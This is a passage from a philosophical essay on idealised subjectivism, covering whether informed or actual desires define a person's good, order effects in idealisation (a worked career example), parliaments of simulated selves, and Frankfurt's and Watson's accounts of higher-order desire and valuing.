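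Sobel's answer seems to work for mistaken wants. A subjectivist can justify discounting the wish to marry the sweetheart without appealing to whether the marriage would be objectively good. The answer is harder to apply to missing wants. Sobel also imagines that he would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. He has no mistaken want to correct here, and it is a stretch to claim that he "really" wants pineapple already. After tasting it he would have a new desire, not a more accurate version of an old one.

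His reason also supports fewer conditions than some theorists have imposed. Yudkowsky's Fred may already know exactly what killing Steve would involve, so accuracy alone might not change his plan. Yudkowsky also imagines him with less hatred. Subjectivists usually accept procedural conditions, such as accuracy or consistency, and reject substantive ones, which require a person to want what is worth wanting. One test is whether a condition rules out wanting any particular thing in advance. Requiring accurate forecasts doesn't do this, but removing hatred comes close, unless Fred himself wants it removed.

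### Whether actual wants are the default

Enoch also argued that subjectivists start out committed to actual wants, so they need a special reason to depart from them. Railton, for example, wanted an account of a person's good that would not be "intolerably alienating". Enoch took this to require a link with the person as she is, not an improved version of her.

Sobel answers that people don't usually feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be very strange to refuse to ask because the desires one would form after hearing the answer are not yet one's own. A parent who tells a child to try something because she might like it is appealing to the child's own tastes, including those she hasn't discovered. Similarly, Sobel doesn't currently want the pineapple, but the fact that he would like it connects it to him. He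 adds that Williams required only that reasons be capable of motivating a person, not that they actually do. Williams thought people sometimes fail to be moved by a reason, which would be impossible if reasons always had to motivate.

The restaurant is an easy case because the advice leaves the visitor much as she was. She wanted a good dinner before she asked and still does. A person might feel differently about information that would end her interest in her religion or her marriage.

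In a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch broadened the challenge, arguing that philosophers who tie value to people's responses rarely count all their actual responses, and privilege some of them. The challenge therefore also applies to theories that don't idealise. In a footnote to the original article, Enoch had already asked Donald Hubin and Robert Noggle why some desires should count and not others. Hubin counts only what people want for its own sake and whatever in fact leads to it, and Noggle favours the desires that people identify with more strongly.

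Sobel had drawn on that footnote. If even Hubin has something to explain, Sobel argues, then Enoch must take subjectivists to start by giving authority to every want, including those that rest on mistakes and those that a person wishes she didn't have. But actual wants were supposed to be attractive because they don't alienate people from their good, and that is hardly true of wants that people disown. Sobel seems to be right. If every plausible version of subjectivism has to select some wants over others, idealisers are not the only subjectivists who have something to explain.

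### The comparison with colour

Jurjako (2026) gives a more recent defence, about reasons for action, in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, where he replies to critics of his earlier book. In that book he held that a fact is a reason for a person to do something if and only if she is disposed, in conditions where she is rational, to do it because of that fact. He compares reasons with colours to explain why he adds the conditions.

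Colours look like properties that objects have regardless of who sees them. Research on vision has persuaded some philosophers that an object is green if it would look green to an ordinary perceiver in normal light. Someone who accepts this will still carry a coat to the shop window to find out whether it is green or blue, even though she thinks its colour just is how it looks in normal light. She can be wrong about the colour under the shop's lamps, so she has a reason to improve the conditions. Jurjako thinks the possibility of error is enough to justify idealising, whether or not the facts are independent of us.

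Enoch's watch example can be changed in the same way. His imaginary watch can't be wrong because he supposes that the time is whatever the watch actually reads. If the time were instead whatever the watch would read with a full battery, the watch could be wrong, and its owner would have an excellent reason to charge it. Similarly, in an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright, a politician's quip seems funny only to people who misheard the heckler's question. They were wrong to find it funny, even though being funny plainly has something to do with making people laugh.

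So idealising doesn't commit anyone to independent values. But the comparison with the revised watch leaves a lot out, since Enoch could ask why the time should be whatever the watch reads when fully charged, rather than whatever it actually reads. For colour, it is enough to answer that people mostly agree in daylight and do most of their looking in it, and little depends on the choice. For a person's good, a lot depends on which conditions we choose, and custom doesn't settle which ones should count.

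Attila Tanyi, one of the critics Jurjako answers, similarly objects that reasons that depend on us may lose the authority that made them reasons, whereas little of importance changes if colours turn out to depend on observers. Jurjako replies that some normativity survives because he explains reasons through rationality and doesn't try to explain rationality in wholly non-normative terms. This protects his theory from one charge by admitting that the authority comes partly from the requirement to be rational, not from information alone.

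Jurjako also defends his view by denying that ordinary talk about reasons assumes independent facts. He cites studies in which people's judgements about morality don't clearly fit that assumption. Sun (2026) criticises Jurjako in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?* and, by Jurjako's account, thinks the studies support neither side. Jurjako thinks even that would be enough to block Enoch's argument about practice, which needs ordinary people to be committed to independent values.

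The philosopher Derek Parfit had used a similar argument to accuse subjectivists of incoherence. He said people ought to learn about the possible outcomes before an important decision because those outcomes may have features that give people reasons to want or avoid them. In his view, a subjectivist who denies this can't explain why informed wants matter. Jurjako answers that outcomes can have features that give a person reasons because of what she is like. For example, a job abroad might mean missing a nephew's childhood. Somebody who cares about the nephew has good reason to find this out before accepting, and she needn't think it would matter to someone who didn't care about him.

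Enoch has conceded that the objection does not apply to revisionary theories, and Sobel has given subjectivists a reason of their own to want an accurate picture of the options. The colour comparison also makes it hard to argue that idealising only makes sense if there are independent values. But none of this explains why informed wants should take priority over actual ones when the information would change what a person wants for its own sake.

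### Managing without idealisation

Actualists hold that a person's actual attitudes determine what is good for her. Murphy, Eden Lin and Stéphane Lemaire have each argued that subjectivists can handle the troublesome cases without appealing to what anyone would want in better conditions. Reitsma (2026) argues similarly, in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, that Jurjako has overcomplicated subjectivism.

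Reitsma uses Williams's original version of the bleach case, in which a man, whom Reitsma calls Sippy, orders a gin and tonic and the bartender hands him a glass of petrol. Sippy has a basic desire for a gin and tonic, meaning he doesn't want it for the sake of anything else. The authority of that desire extends to whatever would in fact satisfy it, and drinking petrol wouldn't. On Reitsma's account, Sippy is reasoning perfectly well but still ought not to drink the petrol, because how well he is reasoning is separate from what it is advisable for him to do.

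The bleach case works the same way. The drinker wants water, which the glass doesn't contain, and she has a standing wish not to be poisoned. To reach the right verdict, an actualist needs to know what is in the glass, but not what she would want if she knew. Even the calculation that replaces her beliefs with a machine's supports this reading, since it leaves her values unchanged. An actualist can accept the machine's answer and describe it as the best way to get her what she already wants.

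Jurjako thinks this is idealisation under another name, because he can't see what "advisable" could mean except what a better-informed and rational person would advise. But bleach won't quench her thirst, and this is a fact about bleach that would be true even without an informed adviser to mention it.

Enoch's broader question still applies, because the drinker also wants to drink from this glass, and the actualist must explain why her want for water should take precedence. The actualist has a good answer, which is that the drinker wants the contents of the glass only because she thinks they are water. This dependence is a fact about the drinker as she is now, so the answer doesn't appeal to a hypothetical version of her.

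The most familiar example in favour of idealising, a person who has never tasted pineapple but would like it, doesn't require idealising. The disagreement is about basic wants, and this person may already have a basic want to eat things that taste good, in which case pineapple is only a means to that. Lin suggests another way to avoid idealising, which is to look at the attitudes a person has in the circumstances being judged. If he ate the pineapple, he would like it then, and that liking would be an actual attitude, with no need for ideal conditions.

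Wants that a person would lose on learning the facts are more awkward. A man might always have wanted to own the house he grew up in, for its own sake, but would lose interest within a month of moving in. Sobel can say that the man wants the house as he remembers it. An actualist can say that owning it is good for him for as long as he wants it, which seems too generous. Alternatively, the actualist can follow Hubin, who treats disappointment as a sign that the person never had the basic desire he thought he had. This is sometimes plausible. But if the only evidence that the man never wanted the house is that he would stop wanting it once informed, the actualist is relying on the idealiser's test in practice, even if that test isn't part of the actualist's definition of what is good for him.

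Information can also do harm. In an example from Reitsma that Jurjako discusses, Sippy thinks so hard about dishonest waiters that he becomes frightened and never wants to drink in a bar again. This hardly seems to make a gin and tonic bad for him now. Jurjako replies that the idealised person should serve as an adviser, like Railton's A+, and not as an example to copy. In a case he borrows from Michael Smith, a squash player who is furious at losing should leave the court, although a perfectly rational player would walk over and shake hands. A good adviser would take the rage into account, and could also consider that the actual Sippy isn't frightened of waiters and would enjoy his drink.

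This brings the two sides close together, since the adviser now works with the actual person's desires and mostly supplies facts. The two sides still disagree about whether basic desires can be revised. Jurjako sees no reason to treat them as fixed, because people's motives include ideals, and reflecting on those ideals can lead people to give up a desire that once seemed basic. He also takes up Sun's question of why a desire that happens to be basic should be a less arbitrary place to stop than an objective fact about value.

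Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks that critics and defenders of idealising both overlook the very different roles it can play in a subjectivist theory. He argues that the central idea of subjectivism itself requires idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. If he is right, idealising is more than a way to avoid bad results, and actualists are leaving out part of their own view.

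Idealisation could have more than one role. One is to correct a person's picture of her options. Another is to help her reach a settled view of her own. A woman torn between leaving her job and staying may lack such a view even though she already knows everything about both options.

### Choosing to be guided

The American philosopher Joe Carlsmith once treated something like idealised subjectivism as his best guess about value, but he came to doubt that it could give anyone an authoritative standard. He questions whether idealising yields a single answer for each person, and doubts that the answer would have authority even if it did. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons it can't explain to him, and warns him that making a world of happy puppies instead would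 be a terrible mistake. He would agree with it if he went through the same process, but a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might also approve of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith concludes that what his hypothetical selves would want is just more facts, and that it is up to him how to respond to them. He can treat these selves as advisers and trust some more than others. If a person found that his idealised self was a monster, he could refuse to follow it, because a hypothetical self has no authority over anyone who doesn't choose to defer to it.

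He also thinks that idealisers can be too passive, always trying to conform to a self that is somewhere else. Suppose that a person should do whatever she would do with full information, and that she then gets full information. If she asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do in exactly her situation, which doesn't help because she is in that situation and hasn't decided. At some point she has to make up her mind without consulting a better version of herself. If her informed self must do this eventually, it is fair to ask why she may not do some of it now.

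Carlsmith's point would be hard to accept in the bleach case, where a drinker who declines to defer to what her informed self would want is about to be poisoned. But she doesn't need to defer to a hypothetical person in order to put the glass down, because she already wants water and the glass doesn't contain any. This actualist explanation doesn't cover cases where information or reflection would give a person new basic wants, and Carlsmith's point has most force in those cases.

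Many people would choose to defer even there, at least up to a point, because they want their better-informed selves to guide them. But that wish is itself an actual preference, so it doesn't by itself answer the objection that an idealised preference is only another preference. Suppose that the drinker's desire to drink has a strength of 8.99 and her desire to follow her informed self has a strength of 5. If only strength matters, she drinks the bleach. To avoid this, an idealiser has to let the wish for guidance, however weak, determine which of her other wants should count. Carlsmith asks why wants about wants should have that privilege, since they are wants too. Someone who wishes that he didn't want a colleague to suffer has two conflicting desires, and an idealiser needs an argument for why the wish should take priority.

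A preference for coherent values has the same problem. Carlsmith doubts that a brute preference for coherence explains why anyone should reflect on what they value. If it were like a preference for a tidy desk, people who didn't mind incoherence would have no reason to reflect, and people who did could remove it by dropping whichever value was easiest to lose. But people facing a serious conflict between, say, honesty and loyalty to a friend usually want to get it right, and they would not be satisfied by a solution whose only merit was consistency.

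The wish for guidance therefore answers the objection for some people but not for others. Someone who has the wish, and who on reflection would rather follow it than her other wants, has given her informed preferences a kind of authority. An actualist can accept this authority because it comes from her and she could withdraw it. Someone who lacks the wish, knows what she is choosing, and is unmoved by what she would want after more thought has given her informed preferences no such authority. An idealiser who thinks she is making a mistake has to find the authority outside her preferences, as Butler did when he derived it from reason.

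## Whether each person has one set of idealised preferences

Someone who wants to be guided by her informed self has to know what that self would want. This is easy in the bleach case, because anyone who wants water and knows what is in the glass will leave it alone. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that it is harder for whole lives, because he doubted that full information would give each person a single set of preferences about how to live. He concluded that defining well-being by such preferences is unworkable. If he is right, there will sometimes be several idealised preferences to compare with a strong preference, and some of them may agree with it.

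### Sobel's four objections

People's outlooks change with age, so the same person may have different ideal advisers at different times. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, uses the example of Susan, who is fifty. We could give full information to Susan as she was at five, at twenty, or as she is now, and the three might disagree. Susan at the end of her life would have the most experience and so is perhaps the best judge, but her many remaining years could go different ways, each leading to a different old Susan.

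Sobel called this the problem of too many voices. crazy88 and their co-author explain that each of the obvious solutions needs further defence. Choosing one age seems arbitrary, and it would be surprising if the informed Susans of every age agreed. Combining their views requires a common scale. If the informed Susan of twenty rates emigrating at +8 and the informed Susan of fifty rates it at −3, the sum of 5 is meaningful only if a point represents the same strength of preference for both. Economists face the same difficulty when comparing how strongly two people want something.

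Sidgwick's requirement that a person judge in the present suggests a better solution. Susan has to decide at fifty whether to emigrate, which is a reason to idealise her as she is at that age. However, what is good for her in old age would then depend on what she wants at fifty, and would change if she came to want something else at sixty.

Two more objections concern how anyone could become fully informed about lives. Sobel assumed that a person can assess some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make her unable to experience another properly. In his later article, he gives the example of someone who has had many first kisses and can't experience another as a person who had never kissed anyone would. Campbell makes a similar point about President Kennedy's assassination. An adviser who lived through 1963 in each of her possible lives, and remembered the earlier ones,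 would be shocked by the news only once.

The adviser would therefore have to forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it. An adviser who also remembers forty years as a trader might see a monk's contentment as dullness, and may be unable to judge what it was worth to the monk. He also thought the process might drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to the original person would stay sane.

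Sobel's last objection is that the adviser might decide that her actual self would be better off dead. Someone who had a brilliant mind and lost most of it in an accident might think her remaining life worthless, although a person who had always lived that way would be content. An adviser with unlimited powers of thought might see any ordinary human life the same way. Sobel accepted that death can be good for a person, but he worried that the adviser would be judging her actual self's life by its contrast with her own.

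The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, calls the worries about madness and contempt anthropomorphic, because a sufficiently capable judge need not have human weaknesses. This is a good reply if the judge is a machine studying the person from outside, but a weaker one if the judge is an ideal adviser, who is supposed to be a version of the person herself. In a passage that Murphy quotes, Sobel argued that people's ability to care about things as they do depends heavily on the limitations that idealising removes. Each human weakness we remove from the adviser makes it less obvious why her wants should count as the person's own.

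Anton Tupa, whose doctoral thesis Gwern describes, rejected the assumption behind the amnesia model. He thought a judge could assess a life from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. This is plausible for easy comparisons. A reader of Gwern's summary pointed out that he could rank a day spent with a good book above a day spent being beaten up by angry baboons, though he presumably hadn't experienced both. But easy cases don't show that every pair of lives has a ranking, and Sobel's argument requires only that some pairs have none.

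### Whether anyone could take in all her lives

Rosati describes the ideal behind these theories as a "birds-eye point of view", from which a person could see what each of her possible lives would be like for her. Her 1995 article argues that nobody could occupy it. Norlin explains her argument by contrasting lives with ice cream. Choosing liquorice over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, whereas choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness changes them, because each life requires sensibilities that the other would stifle. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

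Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her argument applies only to theories that require complete knowledge. A theory that required a person to know everything *she* is capable of knowing might escape it, but would not guarantee a single answer, since she might reach the limit of what she can know in more than one way.

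Campbell accepts that nobody could appreciate a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it at the same time. He thinks this is only a small problem, because people can compare chocolate and strawberry without fully tasting both at once. He proposes a judge who relives a person's possible lives as often as she likes and compares them in pairs. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins and one for each that is too close to call.

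Campbell's judge says only which life felt more satisfying from the inside, not which life she would want. He expects different judges to agree about this, since how satisfying a life felt is a fact about the life. He is probably right, but he also admits that the most satisfying life available to someone might be a serial killer's, and that her informed self might not want it for her. He therefore gets agreement by replacing the question that caused the disagreement, namely which life she would want.

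Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarises Rosati's separate worry about authority. A person told what her informed self wants might reply that this self isn't really her. Rosati wasn't sure how strong the point was, because people might still defer to an informed self who spoke to the concerns that led them to seek more information. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's related argument that these theories identify a person with her current motives and so can't help her decide what kind of person to be. He proposes counting her personal ideals among those motives. Someone who wants to become kinder would then have a reason to trust a sympathetic adviser over an obtuse one. This helps only if the person's ideals don't conflict with each other.

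### The same facts in two orders

Velleman (1988) argued that nobody can actually know everything, so a person who did would need a different psychology. In a passage Campbell quotes, he wrote that "there may be many different alterations that would do the trick". These might leave her wanting different things, and the phrase "if she knew everything" doesn't specify which alteration to make. Campbell also reports Loeb's point that a person's reactions depend on how many times she goes over the facts, since repetition can make her bored, bitter or indifferent.

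The order in which someone tries options can affect which they prefer, even with ice cream. They may like a flavour less after mint chocolate chip than after something Campbell calls Lima Bean Delight. Cleansing the palate between flavours solves this, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for someone choosing a career.

Suppose Ines can become a village schoolteacher or a bridge engineer. She cares about two things, helping people she knows and making things that last, and she gives each a weight of 0.5. Teaching scores 10 for helping people and 2 for lasting work, while engineering scores 2 and 10. Each career is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 to her, so she is indifferent between them.

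She now receives a complete, vivid and accurate account of each career. Each account makes her care more about what that career offers, and the effect is larger the more she already cares about it. So each account raises the relevant weight by 40% of its current value and lowers the other weight by the same amount.

If she hears about teaching first, the weight she puts on helping people rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the weight on lasting work falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Hearing about engineering then raises the weight on lasting work by 40% of 0.3, to 0.42. She has now learned everything about both careers, but engineering had a smaller effect because the weight on lasting work had already fallen. The table shows a second round in the same order.

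| Teaching first | Weight on helping people | Value of teaching | Value of engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 0.50 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| After the account of teaching | 0.70 | 7.60 | 4.40 |
| After both accounts | 0.58 | 6.64 | 5.36 |
| After hearing both again | 0.74 | 7.89 | 4.11 |

Her preference is now settled. Even if she went over everything again with engineering first, she would prefer teaching throughout and finish with a weight of 0.88 on helping people. If she had heard about engineering first from the start, every number would be mirrored, and her preference for engineering would be equally settled. In both cases she believes the same true things and has made no mistake in reasoning.

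The result depends on the assumption that facts affect people in proportion to what they already care about. If each account always shifted the weights by 0.2, the two shifts would cancel and the order wouldn't matter. Experiments could test which assumption better describes how people respond. The example shows that requiring a person to be fully informed doesn't by itself rule out two answers about what they would prefer.

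Sidgwick, Rawls and Harsanyi would each have to accept both versions of Ines. Both have the perfect forecast that Sidgwick wanted, both have reviewed the plans of life as Rawls required, and both could be as calm and careful as Harsanyi wanted. Harsanyi has a further problem because he needs to add a number for her preference to the numbers for other people's preferences, and the number for her preference for teaching over engineering could be about +3.8 or about −3.8.

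Brandt's use of repetition makes the resulting preference more stable but no less arbitrary. Each of the two preferences survives repeated exposure to the facts that produced it, so he would have to call both rational. The job Ines would prefer after cognitive psychotherapy would depend on which file the therapist opened first.

Railton has a better reply. His A+ knows all about Ines, including that the other order would have produced the opposite preference. She also has to say what she would want if she were in the position of the actual Ines, who cares equally about both things. She might therefore conclude that either career would do, but she doesn't have to. Someone who has come to love teaching can know she might have loved something else without thinking her love is a mistake. If she wants Ines to share that love, the two advisers still disagree.

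This problem affects Lewis's account less, because his formula only determines whether each candidate counts as a value. Both versions of Ines still value helping people and making things that last, so both candidates count. The conflict returns when she has to weigh them against each other. Lewis left that to decision theory, but the order changed the weights that decision theory would use.

Yudkowsky's answer depends on how he specifies the extrapolation. If it includes only one order, it gives one answer, but somebody has to justify choosing that order. If it includes both, the answers diverge, and he proposes that a machine act only where the results converge. The case is easiest for an actualist, because the actual Ines is indifferent and can take either job.

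The strength of Ines's starting preference also matters. If she had begun with a weight of 0.7 on helping people, teaching would have been worth 7.6 to her and engineering 4.4. She would then have ended up preferring teaching in either order, with a weight of 0.97 if she heard about teaching first and 0.81 if she heard about engineering first. In this model, the order affects which career she ends up preferring only when she starts out fairly evenly balanced. If people resemble the model, a strong preference based on accurate beliefs will often survive every version of the idealising process. Strength does not protect a preference that rests on a mistake, such as the wish to drink the bleach.

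### A parliament of selves

crazy88 and their co-author suggest combining the voices. On their model, which they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times and developing along different paths. It would then appoint some of them to a parliament, where they could vote and make trades.

Suppose half the members of Ines's parliament heard about teaching first, the other half heard about engineering first, and each has the settled preferences in the last row of the table or their mirror image. A vote between the two careers is tied. Each member values her favourite at 7.89 and the alternative at 4.11, so a coin toss is worth 6 to everybody. Teaching engineering at a technical college scores 7 for helping people and 7 for lasting work, so every member values it at 7 and would rather agree on it than toss a coin.

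The parliament gives Sobel's many voices a way to reach a decision. It also avoids the amnesia problems, because each member follows only one path. crazy88 and their co-author admit that Sobel's fourth objection may still apply, since the members might all look down on ordinary life. They also mention that no member has the experience to compare her own life with all the others. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be insane. The simulated members might also be people to whom the designer had obligations.

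Yudkowsky says in his comment on their essay that the parliament appeals to him less as an ultimate theory of value than as a procedure a machine could carry out. This seems the right way to take it. With 51 seats out of 100, the teaching bloc could vote for teaching, so whoever allocates the seats may decide what Ines's "idealised preference" is, and the members' votes can't justify that allocation.

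### Counting only what they agree on

Under a more cautious rule, one option is better for a person only if every acceptable idealised version of her ranks it higher. This rule can't produce a cycle, because if every version of Ines ranks the college above a coin toss and a coin toss above drinking bleach, every version also ranks the college above drinking bleach. But the rule leaves many pairs unranked, including teaching and engineering.

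It also requires someone to decide which extrapolations are acceptable. The more we admit, the less they will agree on, and a single eccentric one can remove a verdict that all the others share. Shemmer suggests a useful restriction, using the example of a man whose informed self has converted to a religion, which the facts permitted but did not require. The informed self now wants the actual man to convert too, and the actual man reasonably sees no reason to. Shemmer holds that when the facts leave a choice open, what would be unreasonable for the actual person limits what his informed self can justifiably want for him. The facts don't require Ines to choose either career, so neither of her informed selves could demand that she follow its career.

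### Accepting more than one answer

Another reader of Gwern's summary argued that a good theory shouldn't always give a definite answer. A definition of baldness that called one man bald and another not bald because of a single hair would be worse for its precision. Similarly, if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable for her. This is a reasonable view of Ines's case, but it is harder to accept when the recommendations differ greatly.

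Full information can lead one person to different sets of idealised preferences, because it adds options as well as removing them. You would lose the wish to be a famous athlete if you knew the life would bore you, but you would also learn about all the things you would love. A woman might want friendship and interesting work, and above all to protect the environment. One informed version of her might become a marine biologist and another a violent saboteur, and each might be horrified by the other.

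One subjectivist answer is to give the decision back to the actual person. She has no higher point of view from which to judge her informed selves, so she judges them from her own and chooses which to trust. In deciding what to do, she is then partly deciding who to be. The reason for idealising was that actual judgement is unreliable, and this answer still allows for that, because her informed selves can correct her picture of the options before she chooses. She relies on her actual preferences only to settle what the facts leave open. The marine biologist, for example, can first tell her about the pay and the months at sea.

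Carlsmith thinks this is close to the best an idealiser can do, because he sees no neutral way to choose among idealising procedures. A person could ask which procedure her informed self would favour, but she needs a procedure to find out who that is. Ines may end up glad of the order in which she heard about teaching and engineering, whichever came first. If each procedure produces a self who approves of it, we can't use that approval to choose between them.

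If idealisation proceeds in small steps, starting with obvious improvements such as enough sleep and time to think, and each slightly improved self approves the next change, this should prevent sudden leaps to a self the person would find alien. But it wouldn't help Ines, because her first step determines where she ends up. When people have conflicting desires, early steps can change the balance between those desires without anyone noticing that a choice has been made.

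If a person has no single set of idealised preferences, it is less clear what they could be wrong about. Lukas Gloor, a critic of moral realism, holds that people who don't believe in objective moral truths can still be mistaken about their idealised values, meaning what they would value if they were perfectly wise and informed. But there is one complete answer to discover only if different runs of the same reflection don't reach vastly different results. Gloor imagines a setting for this reflection where an AI adviser lets you run experiments on copies of yourself, for instance to find out what you would value if you had read certain authors in a different order.

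Gloor expects most people to find that they partly discover their values and partly create them. Reflection involves many judgement calls, and someone who stays open to every argument indefinitely may never reach a view. He sees nothing wrong with a person leaving some of her values undefined, provided she knows she is doing so. It is a problem if she put off forming convictions because she wrongly assumed there was an answer to find, and would have approached reflection differently had she known there wasn't. On this view, Ines would be making a factual mistake if she were sure that reflection could never lead her to engineering, or if she expected it to settle her career without any choice on her part.

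### An estimate instead of a definition

Many of these problems matter less to designers because, as crazy88 and their co-author point out, designers need only a good estimate of what someone values. Gwern similarly argues that Sobel's case depends on requiring a judge who never makes mistakes. No agent following any moral theory could meet that standard, so an argument that relies on it proves too much.

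This answers the amnesia objections well, because if memories slightly distort the value of a life, the estimate will only be slightly wrong. It doesn't answer the two-orders example, where Ines has no one true preference between the careers for the machine to estimate. Running the simulation more precisely would only show more exactly how her preferences vary.

That picture would still be useful. If a machine ran both orders, it would find that every version of Ines refuses the bleach but that they disagree about which career to choose, so it could take away the glass and leave the choice of job to her. If it ran only the order that leads to teaching, it would find a settled, fully informed preference for teaching and no sign that the other order leads to engineering.

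## Endorsement, worth and conflict as marks of a difference

Ines's two informed selves know the same facts and still want different careers, so she can't use information to decide which preference to follow. Some philosophers have instead looked for a difference in kind in how a person regards the desires she already has. A smoker might know everything about cigarettes, want one, and also want to be someone who doesn't smoke. His craving and his wish to be rid of it don't seem to have equal standing.

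### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of this in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, reprinted in the anthology *Free Will* (Watson 1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

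Frankfurt illustrates the distinction with a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving felt like. The physician wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he may even make sure that he can't. He has a second-order desire to have the craving but no second-order volition in favour of it.

Frankfurt then describes three addicts who have the same physiological condition and can't help taking the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he would like to act on the second desire but never does. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, and may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his craving began to fade he would try to revive it.

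The craving is equally irresistible for all three addicts, so its strength can't distinguish them. Information can't either, because the example doesn't require one addict to know more about the drug than another. Endorsement therefore varies independently of strength and information. A person can endorse a desire that rests on a mistake, or disown a desire despite being thoroughly informed.

Frankfurt uses endorsement to explain which desires are a person's own. The unwilling addict can say that the craving moves him against his will. The willing addict takes the drug of his own free will and may be responsible for taking it, although he could not have resisted. But Frankfurt allows in a footnote that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and for reasons that have nothing to do with morality, and that these volitions express evaluations "only in the sense that they are preferences".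 So he describes a psychological difference between desires without claiming that an endorsed desire is a better guide to what is good.

### One more contender

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) argues that endorsement of this sort doesn't even explain ownership. A wanton doesn't care which of his first-order desires wins, and someone could be just as indifferent about which of his second-order volitions wins. Since these volitions are also desires, adding them to a conflict would only "increase the number of contenders", as would adding a third-order desire.

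Frankfurt anticipated this objection. He accepted that the series of orders has no theoretical limit, but he thought a person could end it without being arbitrary by committing himself decisively. A man who wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work can dismiss the question of whether he wants to want this. Watson replies that the man is merely refusing to continue the series. And if commitment gives the desire its standing, the orders are unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. Ines is more likely to ask whether teaching is worth doing than which of her desires she would like to be moved by.

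Watson's objection has the same form as the objection to idealised preferences. In both cases a person has conflicting wants, a theorist favours one of them because of some feature, and a critic asks why that feature should give it priority. Frankfurt favours the want that is about another want, and the idealiser favours the informed one. If neither theorist has an answer, the wants can be ranked only by strength, and the unwilling addict gets what he most wants every time he takes the drug.

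The unwilling addict already has his second-order volition, so Frankfurt needn't explain why anyone should be guided by a hypothetical person's preferences. But Sobel can reply that information gives a person an accurate picture of the things she wants, while forming a second-order desire does not, since the addict might wish to be free of his craving because of false claims he read in a leaflet.

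The origin of higher-order desires raises a further problem. In his introduction to the anthology, Watson asks about the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people to be content. They may well be moved by the desires they want to be moved by. Watson admits in a note that his own theory faces the same difficulty. On another account of ownership, which Scanlon mentions, a desire may be truly part of someone because of its role in her life or its relation to her other desires, whether or not she freely adopted it. This account wouldn't help much with Huxley's citizens, because their desires fit together very well.

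### Valuing and wanting

Watson's own theory starts from two accounts of how people decide, which differ over what sets the values of outcomes in an expected-value calculation. In the account he takes from Hume, reason only calculates, while in the one he takes from Plato, it also sets the values by judging how worthwhile each outcome is. This judgement can itself move a person to act. Appetites and emotions also move people, but they arise whether or not the person thinks well of their objects.

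"What she most wants" can therefore mean either what she desires most strongly or what she ranks highest. A person may value what she desires but desire it more strongly than its place in her ranking would justify, or she may not value it at all. Watson imagines a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a losing squash player who wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The mother places no value at all on drowning the child, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

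Watson makes the same point with two men who might both give up sex, and whose sexual desires could be equally strong. One thinks sex is worth having but expects a celibate life to be more fulfilling, so he accepts a loss for the sake of something better. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees nothing in their favour, so in his own view he loses nothing.

If Watson is right that valuing and appetite are independent sources of motivation, then people have attitudes that differ psychologically in kind and not just in degree. But this difference between valuing and wanting doesn't show that informed preferences differ in kind from strong ones, because people can value something without being informed about it. A woman may value her work for a charity without knowing that its director is stealing the money.

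For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends she would put forward, in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. She can disown any of these values, but only from the standpoint of others she keeps, and a principle she has disowned is no longer one of her values. This gives Watson an answer to the question he put to Frankfurt. Someone can have a second-order volition without caring about it, but a principle she didn't care about wouldn't be one of her values.

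The answer relies on an idealising condition. Watson requires a cool moment because desire and alcohol can temporarily colour what people judge to be worthwhile. This is sensible, but Enoch could ask why cool judgements should count for more than heated ones. Watson also ties valuing to judging something good. If such judgements can be true or false, they aren't just further desires, but then something has to make them true. If they can't be, Subhan could fairly say that "valuing" is just a grander word for wanting.

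Lewis avoids the second problem because he takes valuing something to be, roughly, desiring to desire it, which involves no judgement that it is good. The unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want to want it, so he doesn't value it. But Frankfurt's physician wants to want the drug and surely doesn't value it either, so the definition needs some restriction. A natural one is that the person must want the desire for its own sake, which excludes the physician because he wants it only to help his patients.

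Watson's objection applies directly to Lewis, who defines valuing as one more desire. Lewis tolerates the objection rather than escaping it, since he openly accepts a form of subjectivism. Michael Smith, in his part of the 1989 symposium with Lewis, explains why some people find this hard to accept. Smith would readily get rid of his dislike of people grinning constantly if someone gave him a method and a motive, but he can't take the same attitude to his concern for justice.

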